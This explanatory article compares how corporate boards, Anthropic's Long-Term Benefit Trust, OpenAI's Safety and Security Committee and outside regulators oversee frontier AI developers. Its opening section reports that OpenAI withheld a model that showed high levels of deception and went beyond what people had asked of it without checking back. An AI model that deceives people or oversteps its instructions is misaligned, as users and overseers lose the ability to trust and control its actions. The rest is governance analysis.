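# Trustees, independent directors and vetoes inside AI developers, compared with oversight from outside

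## What inside and outside oversight of an AI developer consist of

Oversight of an AI developer is the power of people other than its managers to find out what the company is doing with its models and, in some cases, to stop it. It matters most at the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some overseers are part of the company's own legal structure, namely its directors and, at a few companies, also trustees or special committees. Regulators, attorneys general and courts oversee the company from outside. Almost all of the law involved is older than AI. For the inside overseers, it is mostly the corporate law of Delaware, where a majority of large American companies incorporate.

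### One release decision

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that was almost ready for its October debut. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company withheld the model because it showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had also done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, which relayed the Wall Street Journal's account.

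In this case, the doubts led OpenAI to hold the model back. Suppose the chief executive had wanted to release it anyway, and that OpenAI were an ordinary company like Meta or Google. The testers could object, but they are employees, and nobody would have to act on their objection. The board of directors could forbid the release, or replace the chief executive with someone who would hold the model back. Shareholders could vote on who sits on the board, but not on the release. A regulator or a court could step in if an existing law gave it grounds. Without such a law, only the board could stop the chief executive before the model was released.

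### What directors do and what they owe

Section 141 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV* places the business of every corporation under the management or direction of its board, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Directors act by majority vote at a meeting with a quorum, and they can delegate most of their powers to a committee of directors. They rarely inspect anything themselves, and the same section protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from officers and employees. If management tells the board that a model passed its tests, the board may normally accept this as true.

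Directors owe two fiduciary duties, which are duties to put someone else's interests before their own. *The Delaware Way*, an explanation of this law on the state's website, describes both as owed to the corporation and its stockholders. The duty of loyalty requires good faith and forbids directors to use their position for their own benefit. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before deciding and to read critically what management gives them, as thoroughly as the decision warrants. They need to review only information material to the decision.

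Courts enforce these duties leniently. Under the business judgement rule, a court will not second-guess a decision, even one that turns out badly, if most of the directors had no conflicting interest in it and the board acted with due care and in good faith. A judge reviewing the release of a model like Astra would therefore examine how the board decided, and would hardly consider whether the model was safe. *The Delaware Way* explains that shareholders want directors to take risks, and that directors would take too few if they feared a lawsuit over every failed one. For the same reason, a breach of the duty of care usually requires gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful person would do. A company's charter may free directors from paying damages for such a breach, but never for disloyalty.

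The deference has one limit that is important for AI. Directors may not have the company break the law for profit, and they must make a good-faith effort to see that it has compliance policies and that senior managers follow them. Releasing a deceptive model is therefore a matter of judgement if no statute covers it, but a statute that did would make compliance part of the directors' duties.

Directors of a conventional Delaware company may weigh other people's interests only so far as this advances the stockholders' financial interests, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). This seldom prevents a board from being cautious, though the law doesn't require caution either. A board that shelves an unsafe model can nearly always argue that a scandal would have cost the stockholders more. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in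 *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, grant that the business judgement rule leaves safety-minded managers significant leeway, but they worry that the surrounding norms and practices still push managers towards profit.

### What a public benefit corporation changes

Anthropic and, since October 2025, OpenAI's commercial arm are instead public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. A PBC board may shelve a profitable model to protect people outside the company without having to argue that shareholders will eventually gain.

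Under section 365 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV*, directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to the public whose interests they weigh. When they balance those interests with the stockholders', they satisfy their duties to the company and its stockholders if the decision is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself make a director interested. The company must give its stockholders a statement on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require it.

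Only stockholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balance. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. In a private company worth $100 billion, the threshold is $2 billion, so a stock-market listing would let far more investors sue.

The first ruling on PBC directors' duties came on 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing*. The board of MPower Financing, which helps international students pay for their studies, had approved a deal that would lift two lenders' combined stake from 25% to nearly 85% (Wachtell Lipton, 2026). Stockholders sued because a committee of directors had not looked for a better price. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. The court held that PBC directors must instead balance competing interests, and it dismissed the claims. According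 to Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, the court read the "sound judgment" test as ruling out only corporate waste, which is a very low bar. The plaintiffs wanted more money, so the case did not test a complaint that a board had neglected its public purpose.

Scholars are divided on how much PBC status adds. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, collects the doubts: the affected public cannot sue, shareholders who can sue must overcome courts' heavy deference to directors, and the law already largely protected directors who wanted to consider outsiders' interests. Companies can also drop the status easily. Since 2020, Delaware has not required a supermajority of stockholders to approve the change. Elon Musk's xAI, a Nevada company, adopted benefit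 corporation status in 2023 and dropped it within a year, according to *AI Governance*, an essay by the investment fund Variant.

### Advice, appointment, veto and takeover

If the duties leave this much to judgement, it matters a great deal who makes the judgements. An internal overseer is a trustee, independent director or committee inside the company's legal structure that has power over its safety decisions and does not report to the chief executive. An independent director has no job at the company and no material financial tie to it beyond the board seat, though the exact test varies from rule to rule. Internal overseers differ widely in how much power they have over safety decisions.

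The weakest is the right to advise. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has this right, though its members are company leaders and not internal overseers in the sense just given. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the group recommends safeguards for risky models, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that the chief executive, or a person he designates, has the final word on whether a model is safe enough. These details may change, since OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Advice still has some force, because a board that has received a written warning will struggle to claim later that nobody told it.

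Appointment power is the right to elect and remove directors. A Delaware charter can give one class of shares the right to elect some of the board, and then only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works this way. Its trustees, who hold special shares in order to protect the company's purpose, can appoint and remove four of seven directors. Directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, not to whoever elected them, and the right to elect them doesn't include the right to instruct them about a particular release. Appointment power therefore acts slowly, by letting the trustees replace directors after a bad decision.

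A veto is a legal right to block a specified action. It is stronger than a right to be consulted because, as Variant points out, a board that only has to consult can listen and then go ahead. A Delaware company's charter can create a veto by moving some of the board's powers to another person or body, or by giving certain directors extra votes. Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter II* also lets a company promise a stockholder, by contract, that it will not take a listed action without the consent of a named person or body. Such a promise cannot be enforced if it contradicts the charter. A company that breaks it faces the ordinary remedies for breach of contract, so the holder may have to win in court before the veto stops anything. At OpenAI, a safety committee of the controlling nonprofit can halt a release.

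Even a strong veto applies only to the actions specified in its wording. A right to block public release does not stop the company's own staff from using a model they already have, and it cannot be used to make anyone build a safer one.

Taking over management is the strongest form of oversight, because whoever does it can give orders as well as block decisions. A board comes close to this when it dismisses the chief executive and picks a successor. The fullest example is a bankruptcy trustee, who takes over a failed company's management or assets. Anthropic's mission trustees have little in common with a bankruptcy trustee besides the title, because they do not run the company.

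### The same powers from outside

External oversight is supervision by a regulator, attorney general or court. It relies mainly on reports, audits, filings and lawsuits, most of which provide information about the company. In a report, the company describes its own conduct. In an audit, someone else checks that description. In an investigation, an authority demands documents and testimony, usually because something has already gone wrong. Disclosure laws for frontier developers now exist in both the US and Europe, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets out how the company's practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. In strength, a report or an audit is close to advice, except that its reader may have the power to punish the company.

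Rules and orders can do what a veto does. A rule against releasing any model that fails a given test is a veto that lawmakers write in advance, without knowing the model, and that the company must first apply to itself. An order applies to one company and one course of conduct, and an authority often has to sue to get one. Section 124 of the Delaware Code, for instance, allows the attorney general to ask a court to stop a corporation from carrying on unauthorised business, or to dissolve it. But a typical charter authorises any lawful business, so section 124 would probably not cover a reckless release that breaks no law.

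Outside authorities seldom choose a company's directors. McDonnell and Rozenshtein would let them fill one or a few board seats, and also discuss a federal charter for AI developers that a regulator could revoke. Inside and outside oversight can also overlap in other ways. For example, an OpenAI committee's power to halt a release has the backing of California's attorney general, because it appears in a memorandum between that office and the company.

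### Five questions and the competing positions

Arrangements this different need a common measure. Five questions supply one, and the ordinary corporate board gives a baseline for each.

1. Who appoints the overseer, and who can remove it? In an ordinary company the holders of a majority of the votes do both. At Meta that is one man, since Mark Zuckerberg holds about 13% of the equity but most of the votes, by Variant's count. The question includes any override, meaning a power of shareholders, founders or a court to set the overseer aside.
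2. Who pays? Delaware boards fix their own pay, out of the company's money, unless the charter or bylaws restrict this.
3. What does the overseer see? Directors see mostly what officers choose to bring them, and the law protects them when they rely on it in good faith.
4. When does the overseer see it? A warning about a model is worth much more the week before release than in a statement that stockholders receive every two years.
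5. What can the overseer stop? A majority of the board can stop almost anything the company does. A single independent director with one vote can stop nothing alone.

Supporters of internal oversight want to give power to trustees or directors who belong to the company's structure but have no stake in its profits. Supporters of external oversight want public authorities to make and enforce the rules. A third camp would place outsiders inside the developer. These could be embedded evaluators, who have the same kind of access as employees but cannot stop anything, or embedded supervisors, whose pay does not depend on the company and who can halt defined actions. McDonnell and Rozenshtein favour a mixture in which regulators reward companies for stronger internal governance while continuing to regulate them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that shielding a board from shareholders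 will not keep a company to its mission if employees and suppliers with large stakes in its profits can push it away from that mission.

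## The case for trustees inside the company, and Anthropic's trust

Some of the harm an AI developer can do is irreversible. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them, so the release can't be undone. A fine or a lawsuit afterwards does little for the people harmed. This is the main reason to want overseers inside the company. Directors and trustees can learn of a planned release and object while the plan is still easy to change. A regulator who works from reports will usually learn of it later.

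Internal overseers also need no new statute. A company can create them by amending its charter, and it can give them more power than a legislature would be likely to give a regulator. For example, a charter can let a committee stop a product because its members are uneasy, while an official normally needs a legal ground. This mattered to Anthropic's founders. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the company's outside lawyers for the design of the trust, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the founders believed laws and norms did not yet limit AI companies from outside in the way they limit the makers of other powerful technologies.

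In its own 2023 account, Anthropic based the argument on externalities, the costs or benefits that a transaction imposes on people who took no part in it, such as a factory's pollution of a town. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how its conduct affects them, but the general public cannot. Anthropic expected AI to produce unprecedentedly large externalities, and it doubted that directors who answer only to stockholders would deal with them well. Its status as a PBC gives people other than stockholders no way to hold directors accountable for neglecting the public, so Anthropic created the trust to provide one.

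The general argument for internal overseers has two weaknesses. A company that grants powers in its charter can often revoke those powers by amending the charter, and people inside a company see mostly what its managers show them. The value of an internal overseer therefore depends on the details of the arrangement, which are complicated in Anthropic's case.

### A trust without beneficiaries

In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for a beneficiary, who can sue them if they neglect their duties. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, a form that Delaware law allows, and has no beneficiaries. Its trustees must use their powers to further the company's own purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. They must also see that the company balances this purpose with the interests of its stockholders and of the people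 its conduct affects.

Humanity cannot go to court, so someone else has to be able to enforce the trust. Morley and colleagues explain that the trust agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. These are odd enforcers for a trust meant to protect the public, because a company or an investor might well sue trustees for being too hard on the business, but it is hard to imagine either suing them for being too lenient.

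The trust's only property is a single Class T share, which the five trustees vote as a unit. The share pays them nothing and they cannot sell it. The trustees are also "financially disinterested", which Anthropic uses to mean that they own no stock in the company. This removes the most direct reason a trustee might have to favour a profitable release.

Anthropic's own board, however, chose the first five trustees, after a year of searching and interviewing. They included Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The company has no vote, but the trustees must consult its directors and chief executive about new trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the structure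 is a gamble on the character of five people. He thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. By the time of the listing, the trustees included Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and the national security expert Richard Fontaine. Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health executive and one of the original five, chaired the trust.

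The trustees' formal rights to information look strong. They can request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, and they get advance notice of certain major decisions, though the notice doesn't give them a veto. The company may refuse a request for some reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding a clearly unreasonable expense. The notice covers actions that could significantly alter the corporation or its business, wording that fits a merger much better than the release of a model.

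### From one director to a majority

In 2023 the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or as the company raised more money, and Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. The company wanted a gradual start partly so that it could correct mistakes in an experimental design, and partly because it thought young companies work better when fewer people have a say.

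Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026, with a board of seven and a new set of five share classes. Financial Express and NDTV Profit describe the classes based on the company's prospectus, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public.

| Class | Holder | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters |
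| F | Founder LLC, a company made up of seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, from one share |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the trust's directors, with no general vote |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires one |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only |

The F, T and E shares carry no claim on profits. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, Anthropic warned investors that the voting rights of the trust and the founders do not depend on their economic stake and will not be diluted. The company can therefore issue any number of new Class A shares without weakening those rights.

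The holders of Class F and Class A shares together elect three directors. The founders' 50.1% is enough to decide that vote, and the trust takes no part in it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair, hold two of the three seats. The third director was unnamed when Reuters saw a draft of the filing in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that Founder LLC decides by majority, so any four of the seven co-founders control its vote. The Amodeis have two of those seven votes and need two more for a majority.

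The founders probably hold more than 50.1% of the voting power, because they also own Class A shares. The prospectus lists more than 240 million for each founder, or about 1.7 billion in total, though these figures include some options and other rights that are not yet shares.

The trust chooses the other four directors, a majority of the board, but it does not fully control one of those seats. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three directors outright and only nominates the seventh. Nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. Head Topics uses AI to compile its articles from other outlets' reports, so it would be weak evidence alone. However, Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied Anthropic's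 structure, similarly says in The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) that a founder-controlled committee can help overrule one of the trust's four appointments.

Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic counts as one because the trust can elect most of its board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. The trust's power to elect a majority therefore allows a founder to sit on the committee that can refuse the trust's fourth director.

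### Replacing the chief executive

The trustees could not dismiss a chief executive they had lost confidence in, because the prospectus gives them power only over directors. In December 2023, two weeks after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and then took him back, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee, even once it had all its powers (TheWrap, *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*).

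The board can dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and with all seven directors present that takes four votes. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of the seven seats, and the founders choose who holds a third. If all three of those directors oppose the dismissal, the trust needs the votes of its own three directors and the seventh. The trust can replace any of its own three who hesitate, but it can replace the seventh only if the nominating committee agrees. If the seventh seat is empty, the vote is tied three to three and the chief executive stays.

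The founders face a similar obstacle because they cannot remove the trust's three directors or fill the seventh seat with someone the trust has not nominated. Neither side can form a majority without a director the other side has accepted. Deadlock hurts the founders less, though, because managers keep running the company until a majority removes them.

All of this assumes that directors vote with whoever elected them, but they have no duty to do so. A director the founders elected could conclude that the chief executive had become a danger to the company, and one the trust elected could decide he was indispensable.

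In May 2024 Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, recalled telling worried investors and clients that what had happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. That reassurance conflicts with Anthropic's claims for the trust, which would give the public much less than promised if a board that mostly answers to it could never remove the chief executive. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, was more candid, telling TheWrap that she could see something similar happening there. With the board's present numbers she is right, provided that the seventh director agrees.

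### Blocking a release

The trust cannot veto the release of a model. The board could forbid a release by majority vote, but the question may not reach it. Stokel-Walker found the prospectus unclear about who has the final say on releasing a powerful and potentially dangerous model, and Frazier had seen no explicit rule that the decision goes to the board. If managers can release a model on their own authority, a divided board will not stop them.

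Suppose a release that the trustees would consider reckless is ten days away. They would first have to find out about it, from the directors or by asking the company. They could then remove up to three directors and elect replacements, but the new directors would need time to inform themselves before voting, and a fourth vote to block the release. In practice, the trustees would do better to call the directors they have already chosen.

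At the time of the October filing, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, KSL reports. Neither works for Anthropic's management, which is an advantage over a committee of executives. But two directors cannot outvote the other five, so the committee's strength depends on whether the board has given it any power to make decisions itself. Press accounts of the prospectus name the committee's members but don't describe such a power.

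In 2023 Anthropic expected the trustees to focus on extreme events and long-range questions, and to stay out of day-to-day decisions and ordinary commercial strategy. For example, it said the trust could ensure that the company's leaders had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of putting first place in the market above everything else. This is a sensible use of the power to choose directors. But the most attractive feature of internal oversight is the ability to stop a harmful act in time, and the directors have to do that, not the trust.

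### Changing or abolishing the trust

How secure the trust's powers are depends on the rules for changing them. Under the original design, the trustees could agree to changes with the stockholders or, until the trust gained its board majority, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change or abolish the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority was to increase over time. Morley and colleagues call this power a failsafe that protects stockholders against the trustees.

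Anthropic did not give the percentages in 2023. The ones people cite come from Longterm Wiki, a website that uses an AI model to check claims against source documents. Its entries on the charter that applied before the listing describe two ways to bypass the trustees. According to the site, one of them required 75% of the voting power until November 2025, excluding the trust's own shares and the non-voting preferred stock. After that, it required either 85% of the voting power or a combination that involved 75% of the founders' voting common stock.

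It is unclear whether the 85% rule survived the listing. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure is very difficult and needs substantial agreement from several parties, which is consistent with a high threshold, but he gives no number. The 85% figure may be out of date, because Anthropic has since replaced its share classes and the second route referred to stock held under the earlier system.

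It is just as uncertain whether the founders' Class F share would count towards a threshold of 85%, and the answer affects who could abolish the trust. If it counts, the founders start with 50.1% and need another 34.9 percentage points, which is about 70% of the Class A votes. Outside investors could then never abolish the trust alone, because they hold at most 49.9%. If it doesn't count, abolition would take 85% of the Class A votes, and investors could in principle abolish the trust against the founders' wishes. Counting the founders' share would therefore protect the trust from investors but make it easier for the founders to abolish. The old rule left out the trust's own special shares, but the new one may still count the founders' share.

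The consensual route, in which the trustees and a simple majority of stockholders agree on changes, deserves more attention. If it is still open, the founders can provide that majority by themselves, so five trustees and four founders could rewrite the arrangement without asking any outside investor.

The prospectus also covers the loss of either special share. If the Class T share is gone, or has passed to someone not bound by Anthropic's mission, directors must still follow the charter's provisions on public benefit, KSL reports. Hardly anyone except stockholders with enough shares to sue could then make them do so. The founders' share begins to lapse when no more than two co-founders or their successors remain in Founder LLC. Once it is gone, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder.

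### What the trust has done

The trust's best-documented act was appointing Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, to the board in May 2025. Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025) quotes Shah, who cited Hastings's leadership experience, his philanthropy and his commitment to addressing AI's effects on society. Hastings later became the lead independent director. The appointment reveals little about how independent the trustees are, because Daniela Amodei also welcomed it, and trustees who wanted to please management could have made the same choice as independent ones.

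Less is documented about the trust's early period. In late 2023 Anthropic confirmed that the trust could fill one of the five board seats. AI Lab Watch, a newsletter on the safety practices of AI developers, later complained that the company had not disclosed whether the trust had used this right, or who the trustees and directors were at the time.

The trust's reported advice on Mythos Preview is much harder to establish. Anthropic gave only selected users access to this model, which it considered particularly powerful for cybersecurity. The Straits Times treats the limited release as an example of the company's own restraint and attributes no role to the trustees. They may well have recommended it, since their rights to information and their contact with directors would have allowed them to. But they could not require it, and Anthropic may have intended to limit the release anyway. Although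 the episode is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety, it is poor evidence that the trust can make it do so. The same is true of the prospectus's other example, the company's decision not to develop image and video generators, which it made partly to save computing power for other work.

### Whether the trust is powerless

While the trust was still gaining its powers, the newsletter AI Lab Watch argued that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Stockholders could override the trust by a supermajority of unknown size, and a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to reach it. Even without a vote, the trustees might avoid upsetting investors if they knew they could lose their powers for doing so.

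Anthropic had already given its reasons for the override in 2023. It argued that nobody had tried such a trust before, that a first design is rarely right, and that a mistake nobody could correct might be worse than a weak trust. To guard against abuse by investors, the threshold for using the override would rise, making the trust harder to undo as the technology grew more powerful. This is a reasonable defence of having an override, but it does not explain why the company kept the percentages secret, and secrecy was the newsletter's main complaint. AI Lab Watch accepted that some other group should perhaps have power over the trust.

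The prospectus settles part of this dispute. The trust has secured its seats on the board and can fill three of them with people whom the founders and every investor dislike, which is more than AI Lab Watch could confirm. The fear of large investors also looks less serious now, because Class N shares, held mostly by strategic partners, carry no general vote. However, they usually convert to voting Class A shares if a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer.

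But the listing strengthened the founders, who are now the people most able to frustrate the trust. They have a majority of the general votes, three directors and a say over the seventh. Fried told the New York Times that the changes "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how the company is governed. Some investors also object that founders with this much voting power answer only to themselves.

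The trust therefore has some power. It can appoint directors over the founders' objections, and it can prevent the founders from having a board made up entirely of allies. But it can't make the company act on its view unless at least one director outside its direct control agrees. If the founders stay as committed to safety as they say they are, the trust will rarely need to do more. The arrangement is weakest if they change their minds, which is the situation it was meant to cover.

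AI Lab Watch asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, or at least to let an auditor read it and report. The listing has made the division of votes much clearer, but public accounts of the listing still omit much that outsiders would need to judge the trust, including the current threshold for abolishing the trust, the full list of actions that require notice to the trustees, and the powers of the safety and risk committee. They also omit what the trustees have asked Anthropic for and what it has refused them, so outsiders can't tell whether the trustees have never needed to object or have objected and been overruled.

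## A committee that can halt a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can block a model's release, a power Anthropic's trustees lack, though they can change who sits on Anthropic's board. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's commercial arm, OpenAI Group PBC.

The committee's power has outside backing as a result of OpenAI's restructuring. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by critics of the plan, says that in December 2024 the company proposed to leave the nonprofit with charitable projects in fields such as health care and education, but no control over the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control. In October 2025 they agreed not to object to a revised plan in return for 20 concessions.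 The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains California's version of the terms, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises Delaware's, which is nearly the same.

### The terms of the agreements

Under the memorandum, the committee can require measures to reduce a model's risks, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets those thresholds only for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and leaves other dangers, such as political manipulation, to other policies. The framework also lets the company lower its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards.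 The committee could refuse a release because of a danger the thresholds don't cover or because the company had lowered its safeguards.

The committee belongs to the foundation, but the company releases the models, so the two had to sign a contract. The contract gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. If the company ignored a refusal, the foundation could presumably sue for breach of contract or remove the company's directors. California's attorney general could also go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, which the memorandum designates for any dispute about its terms.

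It is less clear how far the right extends. The committee oversees safety practices in both the development and release of models, so its approval right may well cover a risky internal test. But OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that the company has also not explained publicly what counts as a "safety and security" decision. The California attorney general was to receive the contract, so his office should know more than the public.

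On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, rather than balance different interests as PBC directors normally do. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. The same rule applies to the committee's members. It limits the arguments they can use more than the decisions they can reach. A director could not defend a hasty release by citing next quarter's revenue, but could still argue that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals.

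The foundation also holds the company's Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or, in most cases, create other shares that vote on directors. The foundation's board alone decides whether to give up the Class N shares.

Shareholders other than the foundation have only a narrow override. Not For Private Gain found that two-thirds of the shareholders' votes can remove directors of the company, though shareholders other than the foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The foundation held 26% of the equity after the restructuring. If votes follow shares, investors would need about 90% of all the other shares to reach two-thirds without the foundation's votes. They could not choose the replacements, and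 they have no vote on who sits on the committee, because its members come from the foundation's board. The committee is therefore safer from investors than Anthropic's trust was under its original design, which let a large enough majority of stockholders abolish the trust.

The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but may attend all meetings of that board and its committees as an observer. The chair also receives all the information that the directors regularly receive, and anything else the board learns about safety and security. These rights prevent the directors from withholding information from the chair, but they are much less useful if managers have not given that information to the directors.

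The attorneys general have rights of their own. Members of a foundation committee must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction of its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. If any of these except a headquarters move is a material transaction, the attorney general can hire experts to review it at the foundation's expense. The foundation must also give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. OpenAI does not have to notify either attorney general before it releases a model, so they protect the committee's powers but take no part in its decisions.

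### From test results to a release

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is unusually good at hacking. Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, staff first run automated tests and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, uses the report to decide whether the model has reached the "High" threshold, meaning it would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, or the "Critical" threshold, meaning it could cause such harm in an unprecedented way. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the evidence is unclear, the group can ask for deeper tests.

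For a model at the High threshold, staff then write a Safeguards Report, which explains how someone could use the model to cause severe harm and how well the planned safeguards would prevent it. The advisory group can ask for more evidence, or it can recommend release, a more limited release, or stronger safeguards. It tries to make its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as possible.

The recommendation goes to OpenAI's leadership, where Sam Altman, the chief executive, or his delegate makes the final decision. The committee oversees that decision and can intervene, but if it does not act, the chief executive's approval is enough to release the model.

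Other accounts give the committee a more active role. According to a Ukrainian summary by Сизов (2026), *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, TechCrunch reported that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models. An "effective approval right" also sounds like a rule that OpenAI can't release a model until the committee agrees. The difference would matter if the committee were too busy, divided or badly informed to act, because its silence would block a release under a true approval rule but allow it under a power to halt.

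The committee seems to review at least some models before release. OpenAI (2025) described it as overseeing major releases, and its chair has testified about a "final review". A chief executive who expects such a review will probably wait for it. But the published procedure leaves the decision with management, and outsiders can't tell without seeing the contract whether management legally has to wait.

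### Who sits on the committee

The committee originally included Altman and several senior employees, among them the chief scientist and the head of security. Altman left it in 2024, when Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Altman, the chief executive, therefore no longer votes on whether to veto his own decisions.

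At the start of September 2026, however, all of the foundation's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The committee draws its members from the foundation's board, so every member except Kolter was also a director of the company whose releases the committee reviews. OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and to advance the mission and commercial success together. Directors who sit on both boards may also understand the company's plans better than outsiders would.

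The overlap most weakens the foundation's appointment power. If the company's board made a reckless decision, nine of the ten people with the power to punish the board for it would have made the decision themselves. The agreements require directors with both roles to take annual training on their separate duties. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of tax law and nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals, but that for people on both boards "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

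Some directors also do business with OpenAI. Not For Private Gain counts six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to the company or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. In July 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY were joining both boards. Their banks are OpenAI customers. The agreements require a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board judges whether a relationship could compromise a director. Being a customer is a weaker conflict of interest than owning shares, but it gives a director some reason to want better models soon.

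The foundation also has a large financial interest. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, and it received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could lead the committee to favour speed over caution. The money would go to charity, not the committee's members, so the temptation is milder than personal profit would be. But Anthropic's trust has no such interest, since its one share pays nothing.

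Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is now one of its directors and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models. In that job he will stay out of all model evaluations and all matters concerning OpenAI.

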